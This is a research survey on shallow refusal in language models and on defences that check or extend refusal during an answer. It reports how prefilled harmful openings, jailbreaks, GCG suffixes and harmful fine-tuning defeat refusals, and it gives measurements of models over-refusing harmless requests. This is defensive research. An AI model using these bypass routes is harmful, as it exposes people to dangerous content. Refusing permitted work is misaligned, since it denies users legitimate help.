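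The threshold sets the balance between missed harm and false alarms. For the untrained check on Qwen2.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increased the share of requests that ended safely from 75.1% to 93.1%, but also increased false alarms from ten to 38. On Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained check at a threshold of 2 had only five false alarms, and 89 to 91% of requests ended safely under three jailbreaks, but only 48% did under a fourth.

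Mistral is weakly aligned and gave harmful answers to more than half of plain AdvBench requests. The check worked on it anyway, so the link between harmful text and the word "illegal" may come largely from pretraining. A model can associate text with illegality without being likely to refuse to write it. The link also seems to depend on more than topic, since the check raised few false alarms on XSTest, which includes requests about murders in fiction and thefts in video games.

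ℓ depends heavily on the exact wording of the phrase. On harmful answers from Qwen2.5 under one jailbreak, ℓ averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". A single value of ℓ therefore doesn't measure how strongly a model recognises harm, and a threshold suits only the phrase it was chosen for.

The values also change quickly within an answer. In one example about identity theft, ℓ was 4.37 after a general introduction, 0.16 after specific harmful details and 5.29 after a closing remark on protecting people. The request was the same throughout, so the signal depended mainly on the text just written. This is why a single check at the end does poorly. Even with the trained copy, it left only 33.1% of Qwen2.5's answers safe under ReNeLLM, compared with 87.9% for checks during generation.

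SafeProbing hardly changes the answers it lets through. Average ratings of Qwen2.5's answers to ordinary requests went from 4.64 to 4.63 out of 5, and its accuracy in mathematics stayed the same. Checking 20% of positions made generation take 48% longer, while checking 5% made it take 12% longer and caught nearly as much harm. Zhao and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the check. Such an attacker might try to make the model write harmful text that it wouldn't describe as illegal.

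### A new turn partway through the answer

Chat models read a conversation as one long text in which special tokens mark whose turn it is. The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes just before every answer, which is where safety training makes refusal most likely. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when this marker appears again in the middle of a harmful answer. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, needs no retraining:

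1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a copy of the text so far and adds the marker.
2. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
3. If the continuation contains a refusal, the software returns it and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer goes on.

Refusals returned, and the table shows the share of requests that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused when its response already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

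| Harmful requests | Ordinary continuation | After the marker |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests with 100 tokens fixed, but more than 95% after the marker, even with 500 tokens fixed. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates above 95% at all depths for most of the well-aligned models they tested, and lower rates for weakly aligned ones such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

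This is the strongest evidence that "shallow" does not mean "absent". Gemma 2 still has some capacity to refuse after 500 harmful tokens, although the ordinary continuation doesn't show it. The weights and the harmful text were the same in both columns, so the difference between them comes from a few formatting tokens. Unlike "I'm sorry", these tokens don't suggest a refusal, since they also come before every helpful answer.

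The marker also rarely led to false refusals on harmless tasks. With the checks running, Gemma 2 falsely refused at most 0.6% of questions in each of seven tests, which included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The checks flagged 6.2% of safe XSTest requests, while Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of them without any checks. By comparison, asking the model directly whether its last response was harmful caught 95 to 99% of the harmful answers but flagged 20.6% of the safe XSTest requests.

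The result also supports the part of the shallow-alignment reading about position. Refusal returned when the text looked like the start of a new answer, so training seems to have tied refusal to that position. Gemma 2 could refuse 500 tokens into an answer but almost never did so in ordinary generation, which is all a user sees unless someone adds the checks.

### Judging the text or the request

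The refusals after the marker may occur because the marker makes Gemma 2 answer the original request again, without evaluating the 500 tokens in between. The request is still in the context, and Gemma 2 refuses plain harmful requests at the start of an answer. In that case, the refusals would still show that the model can refuse after a long harmful answer, but not that it detected that the answer was harmful.

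Jailbreak prompts help to separate these explanations, because the model no longer refuses at the start. Zhang and colleagues ran four jailbreak attacks on Gemma 2 and Llama 2, with a check every 25 tokens. The marker stopped more attacks than training the models to recover from harmful openings did, which suggests that the harmful text the model had already written contributed to the refusals. But repeated checks also help, because one refusal is enough to stop an answer. If each of 20 checks had an independent 5% chance of producing a refusal, they would stop 64% of answers. Repeated checks would also increase false refusals, so the low rate of false refusals on harmless tasks limits how much of the result could come from repetition alone.

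A second version of the method gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden state at the inserted marker, using harmless and harmful conversations, instead of letting the model write 20 tokens. The hidden states for the two kinds of conversation overlapped right after the prompt but became easier to separate as the answer grew longer, which would not happen if they reflected only the request. The classifier caught 99.7 to 100% of the harmful answers in the 500-token test, flagged 0.4% of safe XSTest requests, and cut the average success rate of the four jailbreaks on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. Its detection rate also stayed near 100% on the DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the marker. But researchers taught this classifier what counts as harmful, so its accuracy shows that the hidden state contains this information without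 showing that the model is inclined to act on it.

None of the attacks in the main experiments was designed to get past the inserted marker. An attacker who knew about the marker could try to make the model comply at the start of every new turn, including the artificial ones. Zhang and colleagues also note that some harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the answer.

A direct test of whether the model recognizes harmful text in its own output would follow a harmless request with 500 tokens of harmful text, and a harmful request with 500 tokens of harmless text. If the marker caused refusals mainly in the first case, the model would be responding to the text it had written. If it caused them mainly in the second, the model would only be responding to the request again.

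## Training methods that extend and protect refusal

Repeating the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer brought refusals back, but only while extra software ran the checks. Some training methods are designed to make the model return to refusing without that software. Others are designed to stop later fine-tuning from removing refusals.

### Recovery examples

In 2024 Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each example joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a full refusal r. The text breaks off in the middle of the harmful answer and continues with something like "I cannot fulfill your request". The training minimises

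α × average of −ln π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) + (1 − α) × average of −ln π(y′ | x′)

The first term raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful opening. The second term helps to preserve the model's normal behaviour by training it on ordinary instructions x′ and the answers y′ it gave to them before this training. k was 0 half the time, which gives a plain refusal example, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The safety data consisted of 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal from the model itself and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy. The weight α was 0.2.

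The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens fixed | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens fixed | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Worst answer over many decoding settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst answer over many decoding settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |
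| Optimised suffix, GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Harmful answers fell by more than 90% in all four tests with fixed openings, which were all within the 1 to 100 token range that the model was trained on. The proportional drop was smaller for GCG, which still succeeded about half as often as before on HEx-PHI. This may be because the GCG suffix stays in the context throughout the answer, so it can weaken a late refusal as well as an early one. The GCG figures average the three most successful of ten runs, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

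The training only slightly reduced the model's ordinary usefulness. On a standard set of instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Few of those instructions come near a harmful subject, though, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. Qi and colleagues had to start from a model that Meta had already aligned, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers used recovery examples from the beginning.

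### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

In recovery examples, the harmful text always comes at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues found that training on these examples generalizes only partly to harmful text that appears after a refusal has begun. They then trained a second model on harmful text at many positions.

For each training request, they made 32 partial answers by cutting a refusal at a random point and adding 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They gave each partial answer τ the score

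Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

H is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most probable of four short refusals. A high Φ means that the model gives a much higher probability to continuing the harmful answer than to returning to a refusal. The training selects the partial answer with the highest Φ, which changes as the model changes, and raises the probability of a refusal after it.

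The table compares attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat for this method and for recovery training that used 50 harmful tokens at the start.

| Harmful tokens supplied | At the start: recovery training | At the start: worst-case training | Inside a refusal: recovery training | Inside a refusal: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
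| 75 | 13.2% | 13.5% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 5.9% |

Worst-case training nearly closed the gap when harmful text appeared inside a refusal, but it brought no improvement when the harmful text came at the start of the response. With 100 harmful tokens at the start, twice the length used in training, both models still gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, so neither had learned a general rule to stop whenever its own text is harmful. Inside a refusal, the model may partly be resuming the refusal from a few lines earlier.

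Results on two newer models were similar, though Gemma 2 did worse with worst-case training than with recovery training when 25 harmful tokens came at the start (13.8% against 7.1%). The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on random insertion points, so the benefit may come more from varying the position than from choosing the worst one. Compared with the original Llama 2, worst-case training also cut the success rate of GCG on 200 HarmBench requests from 34.5% to 2.5%. This doesn't show that it resists GCG better than recovery training does.

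### Staged curricula and the strict claim of shallowness

Kumar and colleagues made refusals last longer without any recovery examples. They kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the training pairs and the reference model. To estimate how hard a pair is, they let the untrained model answer the prompt, turned its answer ŷ and the two prewritten responses into vectors that represent their meaning, and computed

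m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors. A high m means that the model's own answer already resembles the safe response, which makes the pair easy. The training runs in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones, and within each stage it gradually admits harder pairs. At the end of a stage, the current model becomes the reference for the next.

Replacing the reference model probably explains part of the result. The weight DPO gives each pair falls during training but returns to one half when the current model becomes the reference, so later tokens regain a full training signal. The loss also stops penalising drift from earlier stages, which lets the model end up further from its starting point.

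Averaged over three models, the suppression δ of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. A typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less probable with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less probable with the staged version. On average, prefilling succeeded 45% of the time against the standard models and 23% against the staged ones. The success rate was 33% with gradual admission but no stages, and 35% with stages and new references but random order, so both changes seem to help.

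Standard DPO produced a δ of 3.3 from position 20 onwards, which is considerable suppression, although it was not designed to have an effect there. This contradicts the strict claim that safety training changes only the first few tokens, because δ would then be close to zero at those later positions. The evidence is limited because the models had first been stripped of their refusals and the unsafe responses came from the same collection as the training data. DPO also trains on unsafe text at every position, unlike supervised training on refusals, so models aligned in other ways may show less suppression.

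The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that refusal itself becomes less likely after the opening. Despite a 27-fold suppression, prefilling still succeeded against the standard DPO models between 34% and 60% of the time. One likely reason is that DPO lowers the probability of particular unsafe wordings but leaves others available. The training pairs also never contain a refusal that follows a harmful start, so the model learns that the harmful text is unlikely but not what to write instead.

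### Moving the decision before the reply

Ma and colleagues accept that the opening of an answer determines most of what follows, so they fill it with the assessment of the user's intent and a line reading COMPLY or REFUSE. Because the training conversations grow from prompts already known to be harmful or harmless, a simple rule can supply the reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = 1 if the decision matches the known label and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise

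The second condition stops the model from earning the reward by writing only REFUSE. In another version, a judge model scores the reply, and the model being trained can also redirect the user to something safe.

To find out whether the decision line controls the reply, they overwrote it in 104 held-out conversations. When they changed it to REFUSE, even untrained models that had only been told to use the format gave safe replies every time, much as supplied apologies made base models refuse. When they changed it to COMPLY, safety fell sharply in the untrained models but stayed much higher in the trained ones. The Llama 3.1 model trained with the rule was almost as safe as when it wrote its own decision. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision line, although the rule never judged the reply's content.

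Another test forced models to output REFUSE followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of these reply tokens removed most of the safety of models without this training. The trained Llama stayed safe when only a few reply tokens were forced and weakened gradually as more were added, while Qwen3 gained little from the same training.

Random sampling rarely changed the decision. Over 1,248 samples per model at various decoding settings, the trained models switched to COMPLY at most 0.2% of the time. The untrained Llama switched in a few samples, and about two-thirds of those were harmful. For requests like these, an explicit decision seems to remove much of the risk that sampling creates at the start of a response.

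*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the chain of thought of reasoning models. A grader model gives four rewards: for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, for keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, for agreement between the two, and for useful advice alongside a refusal. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing the reward for harmless content did the most damage, cutting the safety score on StrongREJECT from 99.6% to 78.2%. Assessing the request is evidently not enough on its own. Ma and colleagues found something similar when they kept the assessment but dropped the decision line, and Llama 3.1 lost most of its robustness.

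### How later fine-tuning erases refusal

A model that refuses reliably can stop doing so when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Qi and colleagues tracked this change token by token in Llama-2-7B-Chat as they fine-tuned it on a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of the model's answers to the HEx-PHI benchmark were harmful. The share rose to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

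The fine-tuned model's token probabilities differed most from the original model's at the first few tokens, where the losses and gradients were also largest. This fits the idea that changing how a model begins its answers is enough to make it harmful, though fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of later tokens.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, but smaller. After ten steps, 13.6% of Llama 2's answers to harmful requests were harmful when the researchers trained it to write database queries, and 22.1% when they trained it to summarise dialogues. Continuing for more than 600 steps raised these shares only to 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all the damage happened in the first ten steps.

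The researchers suggest that the cause is a mismatch in style. Aligned models usually open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these datasets start directly with the query or summary. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, and the resulting changes to the model may also disrupt the openings of refusals.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They repeated the training with smaller steps at the start, which cut harmful answers from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries and from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on summaries, without affecting performance on either task. The smaller steps made no difference when the training data was harmful, and 89.4% of answers were still harmful. Much of the accidental damage therefore seems avoidable, but deliberate removal of refusals needs a different defence.

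### Constraining the opening tokens

Qi and colleagues then changed the loss so that it limits how far each position can move from the aligned model:

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × ln σ( βₜ × ln( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) )

Its gradient at each token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the weight

wₜ = 2 × σ( −βₜ × ln( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) )

The weight starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and falls as the fine-tuned model gives the training token more probability than the aligned model does. A larger βₜ makes it fall faster. When a token is ten times as probable as it is under the aligned model, the weight is 0.02 if βₜ is 2 but 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones, so that only the first five tokens are tightly constrained.

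The table shows harmful answers after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the share was below 2% in every case.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers behind a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
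| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned the harmless tasks. Most of their scores were within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The largest drop was in Llama 2's accuracy on mathematics, which was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

With the weak constraint at every position, 86.2% of answers were harmful after training on harmful data. Tightening it for only the first five tokens reduced this to 4.6%. The constraint on later tokens was the same in both runs, so this is strong causal evidence that most of the protection on plain requests comes from the opening tokens. A strong constraint at every position was slightly safer, with 0.5% of answers harmful, but the model then solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems, down from 25.5% before fine-tuning.

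Taking smaller steps at the start of training also helped here. Without them, the early updates overrode the constraint, and 29.1% of the answers were harmful.

The test counts only answers whose opening the model writes itself. After the fifth token, the constrained model was nearly free to learn harmful text, so it might do no better than an ordinary model when someone supplies a harmful opening. The constraint also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can use the ordinary loss instead. The researchers propose it for companies that let customers fine-tune models on the companies' own servers.

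Recovery examples make refusals somewhat harder to erase under ordinary fine-tuning. After both models were trained on the same harmful answers, 55.2% of the recovery-trained Llama 2's answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% of the original's. After training on dialogue summaries, the figures were 2.1% and 23.4%.

### Protecting refusal words at every position

Protecting only the first five tokens does not prevent harm that begins later, such as the harmful text that Lyu and colleagues placed inside refusals. Wang and colleagues protect a list of safety tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", throughout the answer.

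When harmful examples were mixed into mathematics training, the average probability of these tokens on harmful prompts fell during training, and so did the model's safety. This correlation doesn't show which decline caused the other, so a separate experiment changed the token probabilities directly. It added 5 to the logits of the 50 tokens at every step of generation, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 148. This cut the attack success rate on harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Raising the probability of these tokens is therefore enough to prevent harmful answers. But the experiment used only harmful prompts, and a boost this large might make the model refuse almost anything.

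During fine-tuning, their method adds a penalty at every position of the answer:

average over positions t of KL( p_aligned(· | S) ‖ p_tuned(· | S) )

where S is the list and both distributions cover only the tokens on it. The penalty gives more weight to tokens that safety training had raised the most. Before the comparison, the aligned model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over the list. The penalty therefore preserves the aligned model's preferences among safety tokens, but not how probable those tokens were in total, which is the quantity closest to refusal mass.

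Shallow alignment also weakens this defence. If a training example contains a harmful answer, that text is in the aligned model's context too, and the model assigns less probability to its safety tokens. Copying its predictions would then preserve little refusal at later positions. Wang and colleagues mix in predictions that the aligned model makes without the user's prompt, which they expect to be less affected. Across four models and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful examples in the data, attacks succeeded 6 to 9% of the time on StrongREJECT and 14 to 30% on HarmBench.

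A similar list can also add refusals to a model. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, build a teacher by adding a refusal direction to a model's internal activations, so that it declines harmful and harmless requests alike. The original model then writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for 50 safety tokens only:

loss = Σ p_student(v) × ln( p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) ), summed over the 50 tokens

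Average scores on five tests of general ability changed by less than one point in each of four models. The gain in safety varied widely. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse, the share of harmful answers fell from 19.3% to 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 17.3% to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B.

This training covers a narrow part of the vocabulary but applies throughout each answer. The model writes those answers itself, and an aligned model mostly writes refusals, so the training would seldom reach the middle of a harmful answer. There is therefore little reason to expect it to help against prefilling.

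### Whether late divergence causes robustness

Recovery training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions and also made prefilling attacks fail. The recovery examples could have produced both effects, so these results don't show that the higher divergence made the model robust. A change of style can also raise the divergence as much as a return to refusal does.

Suppose a base model gives refusal tokens a total probability of 0.0001 at some point in a harmful answer. Recovery training raises this to 0.5 and scales the other tokens' probabilities down in proportion, which produces a divergence of 3.9. The model would then stop half the time at that point. Training that leaves refusals alone and raises some stylistic word from 0.0001 to 0.5 also produces a divergence of 3.9, but the model would carry on with the same harmful content in a new style.

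Real models show a similar mismatch. Standard DPO produced strong suppression late in unsafe responses, yet prefilling attacks often still worked. Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the divergence faded during the reply but the trained models remained fairly safe after a forced COMPLY. They measured the divergence on the original model's text, which has no assessment or decision line, so the peak "near the decision" matches the decision only by position. The divergence on the trained models' own text could look different.

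Late divergence therefore seems to be more a by-product of successful training than the reason it works. The probability of refusal at each position would be a better measure, if researchers compare harmful answers with harmless ones. To test the role of divergence directly, researchers could train one model to return to refusals and another to change its style late in harmful answers, match the two models' late divergence, and then prefill both. If divergence itself protects a model, the two should resist equally well.

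### What over-refusal costs

Most papers on these methods report less about harmless requests than about harmful ones. Ma and colleagues are an exception. The table shows the average share of safe replies on their five multi-turn tests and the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest and XSB, two sets of requests designed to sound unsafe.

| Model | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
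|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1, rule reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1, judge reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3, rule reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3, judge reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

With the rule reward, the log-odds of a safe reply rose by 1.8 on Llama and 2.8 on Qwen3. The log-odds of refusing a harmless XSTest request rose by 0.8 and 1.5, about half as much. If every safe reply counts as a refusal, the gap between harmful and harmless requests widened by 1.0 and 1.3. The training taught the models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, but it also made them much more cautious in general. After training, both refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests.

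Including harmless examples in safety training can reduce refusals of harmless requests. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Sun and colleagues found that safety training raised the average share of harmless requests refused from 4.7% to 47.7% on three test sets. When the training data also included harmless requests that look dangerous, that share fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. In log-odds, the gap between the safety score and the refusal rate on harmless requests was about 4.7 without these examples and 4.4 with them. The examples seem to have made the model less cautious overall without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although the 4.7 gap is imprecise because the safety score used to calculate it is so close to 100%.

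Models trained with the staged curriculum almost never over-refused on XSTest, and their general ability fell by about three points at most. But they were also less strict, and still gave harmful answers to an average of 9.9% of requests on three test sets, compared with 23.5% for standard DPO.

A model trained to refuse at any point in an answer may also interrupt harmless answers by mistake, and a long answer gives it more chances to do so. If recovery training left a harmless answer with a 0.0005 chance of switching to a refusal at each token, 22% of 500-token answers would be interrupted. Crime stories and safety manuals would be especially at risk, since parts of them can resemble harmful answers. Counting only refusals at the start of answers would miss these interruptions, so tests of deeper refusal need to include long harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

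## Reasoning models and what hidden states add

The first token of an ordinary chat model's answer is a good guide to whether the model will refuse. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so their first token only begins the thinking. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. These were an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama (R1-Llama) and a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen (R1-Qwen). The vast majority of responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

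Yang and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the refusal words "I" and "Sorry" through the layers. Both words fell in rank in the deep layers, whether or not the model refused. In the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55, "Alright" had 0.45, and "I" was third with a probability that rounds to zero. A refusal mass measured there would suggest that R1-Llama almost never refuses, yet it gave harmful answers to only 37.4% of the StrongREJECT requests.

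For a reasoning model, the probability of a refusal is an average over chains of thought:

P(refusal | x) = Σ p(r | x) × P(refusal | x, r), summed over all chains of thought r

Researchers could measure refusal mass at the first token after the thinking, but each measurement would cover only one reasoning chain r, which can run to thousands of tokens. Several groups have instead looked for signs of refusal in the hidden states, the activation vectors a model computes at each token.

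### A drop at the first generated token

Yang and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. In the chat model, they found the attention heads that contribute most to refusal and measured how removing them changed the activations at each layer l. This gave one refusal vector v(l) per layer. The refusal score at token t is the average overlap between these vectors and the hidden states h:

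S(t) = (1/L) × Σ h(l, t) · v(l), summed over the L layers

The chat model and the reasoning model had fairly similar scores while reading a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. To compare pairs of models, Yang and colleagues divided the amount the gap widened at that token by the average size of the four scores involved, which gives a maximum of 400%. Across 100 harmful prompts, the result was 189% for R1-Llama, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen version and 20% for R1-Qwen.

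The size of the drop doesn't correspond closely to harmfulness. R1-Qwen had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than R1-Llama (49.2% against 37.4%). R1-Llama's score also fell noticeably on harmless prompts, so some of the drop may come from switching to a thinking format. The comparison for R1-Qwen is less certain because the model was built from a mathematics version of Qwen and its chat counterpart is a looser match.

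Changing the first token is a more direct test. Yang and colleagues forced the model's thinking to begin with the word "Safety" or a longer phrase. They also trained an artificial token, a vector of about 4,000 numbers, on 1,000 safety examples while keeping the model's weights fixed. The table shows harmful answers on StrongREJECT and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest.

| Start of the thinking | R1-Llama, harmful answers | R1-Llama, harmless refused | R1-Qwen, harmful answers | R1-Qwen, harmless refused |
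|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 37.4% | 5.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| "Safety" | 4.5% | not reported | 20.1% | not reported |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 10.5% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| Trained token | 2.2% | 11.6% | 4.8% | 37.2% |

One word at the start of R1-Llama's thinking was enough to remove most of its harmful answers, and longer phrases were not consistently better. The opening of the thinking therefore has a strong causal effect on the outcome, even though the word a model chooses there on its own does little to predict it.

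The effect on over-refusal is known only for the longer phrase and the trained token. If every answer that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, the phrase raised R1-Llama's log-odds of refusing by about 1.6 for harmful requests and 1.7 for harmless ones, and R1-Qwen's by 1.1 and 1.4. The phrase made both models more cautious without making them better at telling the two kinds of request apart, much as "I'm sorry" did with the base model Olmo. The single word may increase over-refusal in a similar way.

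The trained token widened the gap by about 2.4 for R1-Llama and 1.6 for R1-Qwen. The token learned part of that distinction from the safety examples, but one vector can hold only a little of what a model needs to recognise harm, so most of it was probably in the model already. The token's position also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained a token for the beginning of the prompt instead, harmful answers rose above the rates with no added token, to 41.9% for R1-Llama and 64.9% for R1-Qwen.

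Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested the same safety phrase on four other open reasoning models, using harder requests. Olmo-3-7B-Think's rate of harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The trade-off was worse for Phi-4-Reasoning, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 47.3% to 31.9% while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 38.5% to 71.9%.

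### Predicting the outcome before the thinking

Ri and colleagues also asked how early the final decision becomes predictable. They gave Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B 2,500 harmful requests, mostly jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless requests that models often refuse. Four classifiers labelled each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three labelled it as one. Ri and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state at the first thinking token.

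Ri and colleagues report the probe's success as an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Park and colleagues used for jailbreaks. Here it is the probability that a random refused request gets a higher probe score than a random answered one. The measure needs no cut-off between "will refuse" and "will answer", so it isn't distorted when one outcome is much more common. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 when they tested harmful and harmless requests separately. With a cut-off chosen on other data, the probe's accuracy was 76 to 88%, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

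The first token's text was almost useless for the same task. With all requests pooled, a classifier using only that token had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probe. Pooling inflates the probe's score, because recognising a harmful topic is enough to predict many refusals. The separate figures are more informative because they test whether the probe can predict which harmful requests the model will refuse.

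Even so, being able to predict a model's decision from its hidden states doesn't show that the model has already made it. The hidden states might only record how blatant the harmful request is, which would predict the outcome even if the model decided later. A classifier given only the text of the request might also do well. The signal was weak until near the end of the prompt and then rose sharply, which suggests that the models combine the relevant information just before they start to write.

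### Whether the thinking changes anything

To see how far the thinking settles the outcome, Ri and colleagues used a resampling test. For each request they sampled eight chains of thought and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers and recorded the share q that were refusals. The continuation variance is

V = average of 4q(1 − q) over the cut chains

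V is 0 when all eight answers agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. After 20% of the thinking, V was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further with longer prefixes. If the answers were equally consistent for every prefix, a V of 0.2 would mean that about 6% of them went against the majority. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking.

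A low V can come from the request as well as from the thinking. For one request with an overall refusal rate q̄,

4q̄(1 − q̄) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q between chains

A request that the model always refuses has a V of zero at every cut, even if the thinking has no effect. V also measures agreement only within a single cut. A model could almost always refuse after 20% of the thinking and almost always answer at the end, and V would be low at both cuts.

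Comparing models with and without thinking addresses this second problem. Ri and colleagues took 32 samples per request in each mode. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both. So thinking changes some outcomes, but mostly by making a model more or less cautious overall.

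The written thinking can make a model look more undecided about whether to refuse than it is. Three other language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards an answer or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched between the two leanings at least once. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers before and after each switch and found no significant effect for 71% to 92% of the switches. In about three-quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers already agreed before the switch. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real reconsideration seems to happen, but rarely.

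*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS's own reasoning can lead it into or out of a refusal. This is compatible with the resampling results, which concern what the reasoning usually does rather than what it can do.

### The refusal cliff

In an earlier study, *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) located the failure at the end of the thinking instead. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden states and used its predicted probability of refusal as a score for every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, the score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off during the thinking and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking version,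 had little or no cliff.

Yin and colleagues traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads that push the score down. Removing about 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers below 10%. But the heads' output was removed at every position, so this could have changed the earlier thinking as well as the end. Cutting the thinking short also reduced the cliff and led to more refusals, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that thinking made three of their four models more willing to answer.

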